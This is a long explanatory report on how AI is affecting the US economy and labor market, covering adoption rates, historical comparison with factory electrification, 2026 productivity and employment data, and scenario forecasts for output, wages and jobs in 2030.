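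Software engineering is Narayanan's main example. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that works for the customer, and estimates that writing code was only about a third of it. If AI speeds up a share *e* of a job by a factor of *k*, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − *e* + *e*/*k*).

If *e* is one third, coding ten times faster makes an engineer 1.43 times as productive, and even instant coding would raise that only to 1.5 times. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are growing, which would lower these figures.

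Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Either AI has sped up much more than a third of their job or the extra code is worth much less per line, and both are probably true to some extent.

Cheaper work can also increase demand. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. He also cites cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers. But that protection was temporary, and the number of US tellers has fallen since about 2010 as customers moved to banking by phone. His evidence on translators is also mixed. In July 2026 he said their employment had been more or less stable, but the 2025 essay listed them among the few occupations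 with substantial job losses.

### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical evidence is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. Frank Sprague developed a practical industrial motor over the next few years, and Nikola Tesla patented an alternating-current motor in 1888, so the technology was largely available by 1890.

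The economic historian Paul David studied the slow spread of electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Motors took roughly another 20 years to provide half of factory power. Productivity growth in manufacturing did not jump until the 1920s, some 40 years after the Pearl Street power station opened.

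The main reason was the design of the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Shafts lose power over distance, so owners built upward and put the machines that needed the most power near the engine. When owners first bought electric motors, they often replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but hardly changed the work.

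The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor, and stop one without affecting the others. Removing the shafts and belts also made room overhead for cranes and skylights. Factories had to change their hiring and training too, because workers had more autonomy in the new layouts.

Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait. Their old buildings still worked, and electricity was expensive until power companies built larger stations and wider networks. Few engineers knew how to design the new factories, and they learned by experimenting in one industry after another.

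David found that annual TFP growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s. Growth tended to speed up more in industries that installed more motors for individual machines, and the spread of these motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. That is good evidence that redesign mattered, but it is a correlation from one country, and it leaves the other half of the acceleration to other causes. The 40 years are also hard to apply to AI, because there is no agreed starting date. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 is the early 2060s, but forty years from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, is the early 2050s.

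### Which of these delays apply to AI

AI users need much less new equipment than electricity users did. Most offices already have computers and internet connections, so an AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. The cost of computing also halves about every two years, at the average pace Wiblin reports. And an AI agent can help install itself by writing the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas people had to rewire factories for electricity.

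Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant release has probably made adoption slightly faster. But they think it makes adoption feel much faster, because people have to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. In the 1990s, most people had years to get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house before they could afford it at home.

One of their own examples suggests that software can remove some barriers to adoption very quickly, rather than over decades. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on a given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switches to reasoning automatically, and the use of reasoning rose dramatically because users no longer had to choose it themselves.

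Laws can slow the adoption of AI even as the software improves. A hospital is still liable for a missed diagnosis, and only legislators and regulators can allow a machine to prescribe drugs. Some institutions also change slowly even when their problems are obvious. US air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century. Competition can also offset the gains from AI. For example, AI has made it easier to file lawsuits, which creates more work for the lawyers on the other side.

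### How many firms use AI, and how much

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share that reported using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. The bureau then broadened the question from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function. By early 2026 the share was about 18 percent, but much of that increase came from the new wording.

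These figures count a firm that uses AI once in two weeks the same as one that has reorganized around it. Surveys of working hours better measure how heavily people use AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that people got 25 percent more done in the hours when they used it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran the August 2024 survey, later found that the share of work hours grew from 4.1 percent in November 2024 to 5.7 percent in August 2025.

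The spread of AI can be roughly compared with that of electricity. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. On this curve, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] rises by a constant amount *r* each year, where *p* is the share that has adopted the technology.

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share | *r* | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory power from electric motors | 5%, 1899 | 50%, about 1919 | 0.15 | about 1919 |
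| US firms using AI (old question) | 3.7%, Sept. 2023 | 9.7%, Aug. 2025 | 0.54 | late 2029 |
| US work hours using generative AI | 4.1%, Nov. 2024 | 5.7%, Aug. 2025 | 0.46 | autumn 2031 |

On this measure, AI is spreading through working hours about three times as fast as electric motors spread through factories. The date in the last row could easily shift, because it is based on only two surveys, nine months apart. If the true share in August 2025 was 5.2 percent, AI would not reach half of all working hours until 2034. That would still be much faster than the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected, since they forecast about 10 percent in 2030.

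Wide use would not transform the economy by itself. If AI assisted half of all hours worked and people still got 25 percent more done in those hours, output per hour would rise by 12.5 percent. Over 20 years, that would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. The effect would be much larger only if AI saved far more time per task or firms reorganized work around it, as factories did when they adopted single-floor layouts suited to electric motors.

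### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah shows how a regulator can let AI into high-stakes work gradually. The state had already allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the decisions afterward for patients 101 to 500, then check a weekly sample for later patients.

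The pilot fits much of what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Physicians shift from prescribing to supervising, and then from checking everything to auditing. The AI does a high-stakes task with little supervision, but it is far from general-purpose, since it can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments.

The speed of Utah's pilot fits less well with a timeline of decades. A popular service could treat 500 acne patients in weeks, so the rules could move from full approval to spot checks within months. If other states accept Utah's results and regulators reuse the same stages for other conditions, licensing may delay AI by years instead of decades. The delay could be much longer if each state requires its own pilot for each condition. Mild acne is also an easy first case, because a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting harm.

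### AI that could take over a whole job

The strongest objection to the electricity comparison is that firms may not need to reorganize for AI that can do everything an employee does. Offices are already set up for people, who read email, join meetings and ask questions when they are unsure. The AI Futures Project argues that AI resembles a person in these ways and so fits easily into existing work, much as a lawyer can consult a paralegal without redesigning the firm.

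The electric motor may be a poor guide to how much firms would gain from AI that can replace workers. It was a near-perfect replacement for a steam engine, yet achieved little on its own. But power was usually only a few percent of a factory's costs, so even free power would have saved little. Labor, by contrast, receives about 60 percent of US national income. A firm that could replace an employee with AI at a tenth of the cost would save a great deal, even without reorganizing.

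Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this conclusion but reject its premise. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement from November 2025 by authors from both sides. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that if strong AGI were in wide use within ten years, the normal-technology view would be wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can build such a system by itself. They expect it to need long experience of real work, gained only as fast as the real world allows, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

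The AI Futures Project also thinks its forecast would change little if most firms adopted AI slowly. In its scenario, the users who matter first are AI laboratories, governments and the military. The laboratories face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone, and the more capable AI they build could help overcome obstacles to adoption elsewhere.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since mid-2026

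Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position as AI has improved. *At a glance* lists a June 2026 essay arguing that AI won't replace software engineers and an August one reporting, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan made the general case again in October on The Ezra Klein Show (*Intelligence Isn’t Power*, 2026). His book with Kapoor on the subject is due in 2027.

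In the July keynote, Narayanan went further than before on two points. He said existing models may already be capable enough to transform the economy, given "a couple of decades" of work on reliability, regulation and unwritten knowledge. Erdil gave a similar timeline for automating remote work, but expected the delay to come mainly from building the AI. Narayanan also took seriously the possibility that AI could soon design its own successor. He doubted this would quickly put people out of work, because much of what slows progress lies outside the laboratory. For example, a new drug would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

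Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts about AI research look weaker than their forecasts about adoption. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself, but in November 2026 METR attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI. The joint statement they signed with the *AI 2027* authors predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI was already producing major new results in mathematics by late 2026. Narayanan had predicted that AI would do best on work a computer can check, such as proofs, which also don't have to wait for clinical trials or changes in the law. He and Kapoor have said that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

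## The United States economy in 2026, with capable AI and ordinary productivity

The United States is the best place to look for early effects of AI, because its companies build the most capable models and spend the most on data centers. In late 2026 its output was growing fast and unemployment was low, but productivity was growing at an ordinary rate. AI has so far affected the economy mostly through spending on data centers and rising share prices. It may also have reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations.

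### Growth, productivity and the labor share

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). This means output would grow 4.3 percent if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output rose 1.1 percent during the quarter itself. The annual rate in the second quarter was 2.2 percent.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the revision largely to new figures for software prices. If software costs less than statisticians thought, the same spending buys more of it, so measured output rises even though companies did nothing different.

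Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's estimate does not reflect the GDP revision. It could rise to about 2.4 percent if the whole revision applies to nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. It grew by nearly 3 percent a year around 2000, when firms were adopting the internet.

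The labor share of nonfarm business output was 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune.

### How much of the growth comes from data centers

Companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centers and the computers and communications equipment in them. That is roughly 2.5 percent of GDP, more than the telecom boom of the late 1990s reached, as the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026). The effect on GDP is much smaller because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Statisticians calculate

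GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $75 million on servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by only $25 million.

Furman assumes that three quarters of the spending goes on imports, with the share ranging from about 10 percent for construction to nearly 90 percent for computers. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, and imports made up about one percentage point of that. When he put these figures into the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy, GDP was about 0.3 percent higher than without the boom, and unemployment was 0.1 percentage points lower. The boom began in mid-2024, so this averages little more than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year.

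The stock market has added about as much to GDP. Seven companies account for roughly two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including this effect, Furman estimates that GDP is 0.6 percent higher and unemployment 0.3 points lower. If the building boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point the year after.

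These estimates are far below those that circulated in 2025. Furman had calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of that year (Jacobs, *Nearly all US growth in 2025 tied to AI*, 2025). That calculation didn't subtract imports, and it included software and equipment unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs economists later said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025 (The Spokesman-Review, *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, 2026). The forecasting firm Capital Economics estimated the contribution at 0.3 percentage points and expects about the same for 2026 (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, 2026).

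The US economy grew 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, even though trade subtracted 3.2 percentage points from growth, according to a Chinese market report, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%* (牛, 2026). Spending within the United States must therefore have added about 7.5 points. Only part of that spending was on AI, since consumer spending also grew at an annual rate of 4.2 percent.

Other kinds of investment have weakened. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Factory construction fell by 22 percent over the past year and office construction by 13 percent. The boom may have contributed to these declines by pushing up interest rates, an effect that the Federal Reserve's model includes.

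### Whether AI has raised productivity

Furman's estimates leave out any gains from using AI at work. He thinks these gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Productivity growth began to pick up too early for AI to be the only cause. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, the economist Chad Syverson traces the current pace of about 2.2 percent a year back to mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. Syverson notes that more people had been changing jobs and starting businesses as the pandemic eased, which fits the timing better. AI could still be contributing now. Four Federal Reserve economists reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), calling AI's effect on overall productivity small so far.

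A small effect is what current use of AI would lead one to expect. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of the work in the economy, and that people used it for about a tenth of that. At the low end of their range, AI makes people 35 percent more productive at the tasks they use it for, which is a gain of 0.30 in logarithms. With labor receiving 60 percent of income, the effect on TFP is roughly

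0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25 percent.

At the high end, with a gain of 57 percent per task, the total effect since these tools appeared is 0.38 percent. The November revision alone changed the level of GDP by about 0.2 percent, so economists could not reliably detect an effect of this size in national statistics.

The surveys of working hours described earlier imply a larger effect. A 25 percent gain in the 5.7 percent of hours that AI assisted in August 2025 would make output per hour 1.4 percent higher. Spread over the period since ChatGPT's release, that is about half a percentage point a year, which would be a large part of the recent improvement in productivity. The national figures can't show which estimate is more accurate, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

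The way statisticians record investment could also hide early gains. Suppose a firm of 100 people has five of them spend a year reorganizing its work around AI. The other 95 produce 5 percent less than the full staff did, so measured productivity falls, although the firm has built something of lasting value. If the new system later raises output, measured productivity rises by more than it should, because the statistics never counted the investment. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies it to AI.

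Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who helped develop the J-curve idea, thought by February 2026 that the United States had entered the "harvest phase", when the gains appear (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Productivity growth had doubled in 2025, but the 2.1 percent recorded for the year to the third quarter shows no further acceleration. A long J-curve could explain that too, so the idea is hard to test for now.

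GDP also omits many benefits, which would not change measured productivity even if they were large. If someone uses a free chatbot to help with a tax form, they save time but GDP doesn't rise, and it falls if they would otherwise have paid an accountant. A mathematical proof has no market price, so GDP includes at most the cost of producing it.

### Jobs and pay across the economy

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Hiring had improved earlier in the year, partly because of AI. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that construction firms, which cut 4,000 jobs in 2025, added 95,000 between January and October. They hired partly to build data centers.

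The unemployment rate is low partly because fewer people are looking for work. The labor force was about 1.04 million smaller than a year before, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026). If all those people had stayed in the labor force and failed to find jobs, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6 percent. Economists mostly attribute the decline to retirements and tighter immigration. The number of people who want a job but aren't looking for one fell in November, so there is little sign that the unemployment rate is missing a large rise in discouraged workers.

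Pay is weaker than employment. Average hourly earnings rose by 3 percent over the year to November, while consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics' broader measure of hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by only 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, less than half the growth in productivity. When compensation grows about 1.1 percentage points more slowly than productivity, a labor share of 53 percent falls by roughly 0.6 points in a year, assuming the prices workers pay rise as fast as the prices businesses charge.

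AI is only one possible cause of the fall in the labor share. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, says the share was fairly steady at 60 to 65 percent for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. He says the fall sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep over the past year. Barr attributes some of the fall to measurement problems but still sees a clear downward trend after adjusting for them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. Higher oil prices can also lower the share, because they raise energy companies' profits without raising pay.

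Data centers could reduce labor's share of output even if AI doesn't replace any workers. The output used to calculate that share includes the money firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips need replacing after a few years. As firms own more of these chips, replacement takes up more of output, which reduces labor's share.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

A national average can hide losses in particular occupations, so economists compare jobs where people can use AI heavily with jobs where they can't. The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses monthly records of individual workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States.

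*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* was revised in August 2026 with data up to the middle of the year. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by 10 percent in the rest, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. That is a gap of 19 percent (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 13 percent a year earlier. The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and pay changed little. Across workers of all ages, there was almost no difference in employment between exposed and unexposed jobs.

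The losses were in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers in jobs that depend more on practice did better. This fits the idea that AI can replace much of what a new graduate knows but less of what people learn on the job.

Layoffs at technology companies and rising interest rates could produce a similar pattern, but the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. They describe their results as patterns, not as a measure of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the differences are larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, as InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) explains in Greek.

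Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a similar pattern by industry, as klementoninvesting describes in *Graduating in the age of AI*. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell in the 20% of industries most exposed to AI, but employment of older workers in those industries did not. Some of these trends go back to the pandemic.

Employers' answers to a New York Fed survey fit a slowdown in hiring better than a wave of layoffs. Four percent of service firms that use AI had laid off workers because of it in the past six months, according to TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended*. Another 15 percent said AI had led them to hire fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13 percent said it had led them to hire more.

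The strongest evidence against an effect on young people comes from Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. They checked whether unemployment had risen more among recent graduates than among older graduates or young people without a degree, since a similar rise in all three groups would probably have a cause that affected everyone. They found no statistically significant difference, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

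Both results can be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so hiring in exposed occupations can fall without unemployment rising. If 40 percent of young workers had been in the exposed jobs, the changes in the ADP data would leave total employment of young workers 1.6 percent higher. Fairlie and Wu may also have missed a modest effect, since a household survey reaches a limited number of recent graduates in three months.

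Evidence on pay is thinner. Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of the investment firm Apollo found that after 2023, inflation-adjusted wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, with no significant effect on employment. These results are almost the reverse of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers. But only 11 of the 321 occupations studied counted as highly exposed, and the economist Ben Zipperer considers that too few to establish a link, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026).

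It is fairly clear that young people have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI, but less clear how much of this AI caused. A Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. Another review, by Carollo and colleagues, accepts that AI is having some effect on people early in their careers. Neither review finds good evidence that AI has reduced total employment.

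### Two readings of the same figures

Korinek and colleagues say that, given these muted effects on the labor market, AI's economic effects may remain small or a much larger change may have only just begun. Their scenarios through 2030 start from the same point in mid-2026 and barely diverge until after 2027. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, similarly says that AI's effects on jobs so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to 15 years.

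Companies' spending suggests that they expect the larger change. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that this spending makes financial sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level. That alone would add five percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030, and further advances could add much more. The calculation assumes that the companies are judging their prospects well, which investors in telecom networks failed to do in the late 1990s. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, the economist Jared Bernstein estimates that the AI industry has just under $300 billion in revenue and would need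 $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the planned investment.

Several measures could separate the two readings within a few years. Korinek and colleagues suggest tracking how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much time it saves per task, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. They put unemployment among office and professional workers at 2.9 percent. That rate would barely change by 2030 if AI's effects stay small, and would reach about 18 percent in their most extreme scenario. Relative pay might be just as informative, because wages for electricians and care workers should rise much faster than wages for analysts and managers if AI replaces office work on a large scale.

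Total factor productivity would be a better guide than GDP, because data center construction can raise GDP even without productivity gains. The age at which the employment gap disappears in the ADP data would also be informative. If AI mainly makes first jobs harder to get, the gap should move slowly up the age range as today's 22-year-olds get older. If AI learns the skills that now protect experienced workers, the gap should appear among people in their thirties and forties well before today's 22-year-olds reach that age.

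Firms often put off reorganizing while business is good, then cut staff when sales fall in a recession. In earlier recoveries, they eventually hired many people back. Furman fears that after the next recession they might use AI instead, so the lost jobs would not return.

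## Scenarios for output, wages and jobs in 2030

Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual US growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points to more than 15. Many of these estimates are based on versions of the same formula, so the gap can be traced to particular inputs.

### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7 percent in ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known low estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He used Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of all costs times the proportion by which their cost falls.

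Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists Acemoglu's inputs. AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy. Firms would find it worth automating 23 percent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of all tasks. On each one, AI would save 27 percent of the labor cost. Labor makes up about 57 percent of total costs, so the gain is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071.

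That is a rise in TFP of 0.71 percent over a decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to 0.66 percent in the version published in 2025.

Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the 27 percent came from early experiments on tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task easy if it has a clear measure of success and a simple link between what the worker does and the result, as in transcribing a recording. Hard tasks lack these features. A doctor with a coughing patient, for example, has to weigh many details and may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. Without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate what people typically do, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Allowing for hard tasks lowered Acemoglu's original estimate to 0.53 percent.

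Critics object that these inputs hold AI close to its abilities in 2023. The 23 percent, for example, came from a study of image-recognition software. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same kind of formula but assumes that models keep improving. In experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8 percent. If that continued for ten years, tasks would take 57 percent less time than at the start, and the paper estimates that productivity would rise by 19.9 percent.

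Better models alone could not raise TFP by close to 20 percent if Acemoglu's other inputs stayed the same. Even if AI did his 4.6 percent of tasks at no cost, TFP would rise by only 0.046 × 0.57 = 2.6 percent. To get near 20 percent, firms would have to use AI for far more of the economy's work.

Data from 2026 suggest that Acemoglu was about right on cost savings but underestimated how widely AI would be used. At the low end, Korinek and colleagues use a productivity gain of 35 percent per task, which cuts a task's cost by 26 percent, almost exactly his figure. They estimate that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. At the pace AI was spreading in 2025, that share would reach his figure of 4.6 percent in about two and a half years, well before the end of the decade his forecast covers.

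Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks has held up fairly well, since AI is still best at work that a computer can check. But the link between effort and result in a major mathematical proof is complex, so a clear measure of success may matter more than his other condition, that this link be simple.

### Other estimates on the same scale

Cunningham lists 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025, which don't all measure the same thing. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) and 0.4 to 0.9 points to output per worker. Output per worker rises about 1.5 times as much as TFP because firms also invest in more equipment. The table shows Acemoglu's estimate multiplied by 1.5 to convert it to output per worker.

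| Estimate | Extra growth per year (percentage points) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | Firms automate 4.6% of tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | AI affects about 10% of GDP, later 15% |
| OECD | 0.4–0.9 | AI cuts the cost of a task by 30% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh | about 16 | Machines can do every task within 20 years |

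The OECD's saving per task is hardly larger than Acemoglu's, so its higher total must come from other parts of its estimate. It includes the benefit to other industries when their suppliers become cheaper, and subtracts something for spending that shifts toward work where productivity grows slowly, such as health care. AI Frontiers attributes much of the gap between the OECD and Goldman Sachs to how fast firms can adopt AI given regulation, liability and old habits. Goldman's ten years of faster growth begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI, so its 1.5 points could come well after 2030.

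Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that if machines could do every task, economic growth would rise about tenfold, to 18 percent a year. They also modeled a world in which people always have harder tasks left to do. Korinek and Acemoglu differ mostly about the technology. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale that AI keeps moving up, whereas Acemoglu expects AI to make little progress on a large class of work. Epoch AI's GATE model gives a growth rate of 30 percent, but Erdil, its lead author, said he did not expect US growth to average that over the next ten years.

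### How the Anthropic Institute's model works

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published scenarios that put cautious and extreme views into one model. The model divides US workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers and cover management, professional, sales and office work, including nursing and teaching. The other 38 percent work in jobs such as construction, cooking, cleaning and driving, and the model assumes that AI does none of their work.

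For AI to raise productivity in contract review, for example, it has to be able to help with the task, and law firms have to use it. In the model, "diffusion" is the share of reviews they do with AI, and the gain per task is how much cheaper each of those reviews becomes. Multiplying these three factors by labor's share of income gives the rise in TFP, much as in Acemoglu's calculation.

The next input, the automation share, mostly affects who receives the income. If a lawyer reviews the contract with AI's help, the money still pays for the lawyer's time, but if AI does the review alone, all the money for that work goes to the owners of the machines, even if using AI saves very little. About half of conversations in Claude's chat application already look like automation, as do three quarters of the requests that other companies' software sends to Claude.

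New tasks return some work to people. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* gives the example of a nurse who might have to check care plans written by AI. In the US, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but replaced about half of the automated work over the following 30 years.

The last part of the model covers the search for work. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs look in both groups of occupations, but a software engineer can't immediately become an electrician. The model assumes that, in normal times, searching outside a worker's own group is 17 percent as effective as searching inside it. Employers in the growing occupations also take time to create jobs, and people are unemployed while they wait.

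The three scenarios differ in all of these inputs.

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (share of that work done with AI) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search outside own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

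### Results for 2030

All the results are for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are compared with what they would have been without AI.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
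| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), US GDP reaches about $44.4 trillion instead of $33.6 trillion, and unemployment exceeds its peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

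The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios add about 0.3, 1.3 and 4.7 percentage points a year to growth, averaged over the six years from the start of 2024. The modest scenario falls between the Penn Wharton and OECD estimates, and the substantial one is close to Goldman Sachs's. Even in the modest scenario, TFP rises as much by 2030 as Acemoglu expected it to rise in a decade. The extreme scenario's 15.4 percent growth is for a single year, when AI is spreading quickly through office work, and the model does not run past 2030.

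From 2025 to 2030, growth averages about 2.3, 3.6 and 7.6 percent a year in the three scenarios. In the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, economists who imagined rapid AI progress predicted 3.3 percent. This is slightly less than in the substantial scenario, although they imagined more capable AI than even the extreme scenario includes.

### Why the results grow faster than the inputs

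No single input in the extreme scenario is wildly different from the modest one. AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, diffusion is three times as high and the gain per task, which the model measures in logarithms, is 2.7 times as large. But the model multiplies them, and 2.5 × 3 × 2.7 is about 20. The approximate gains in TFP are

- modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.7 percent
- substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent
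- extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 14.4 percent.

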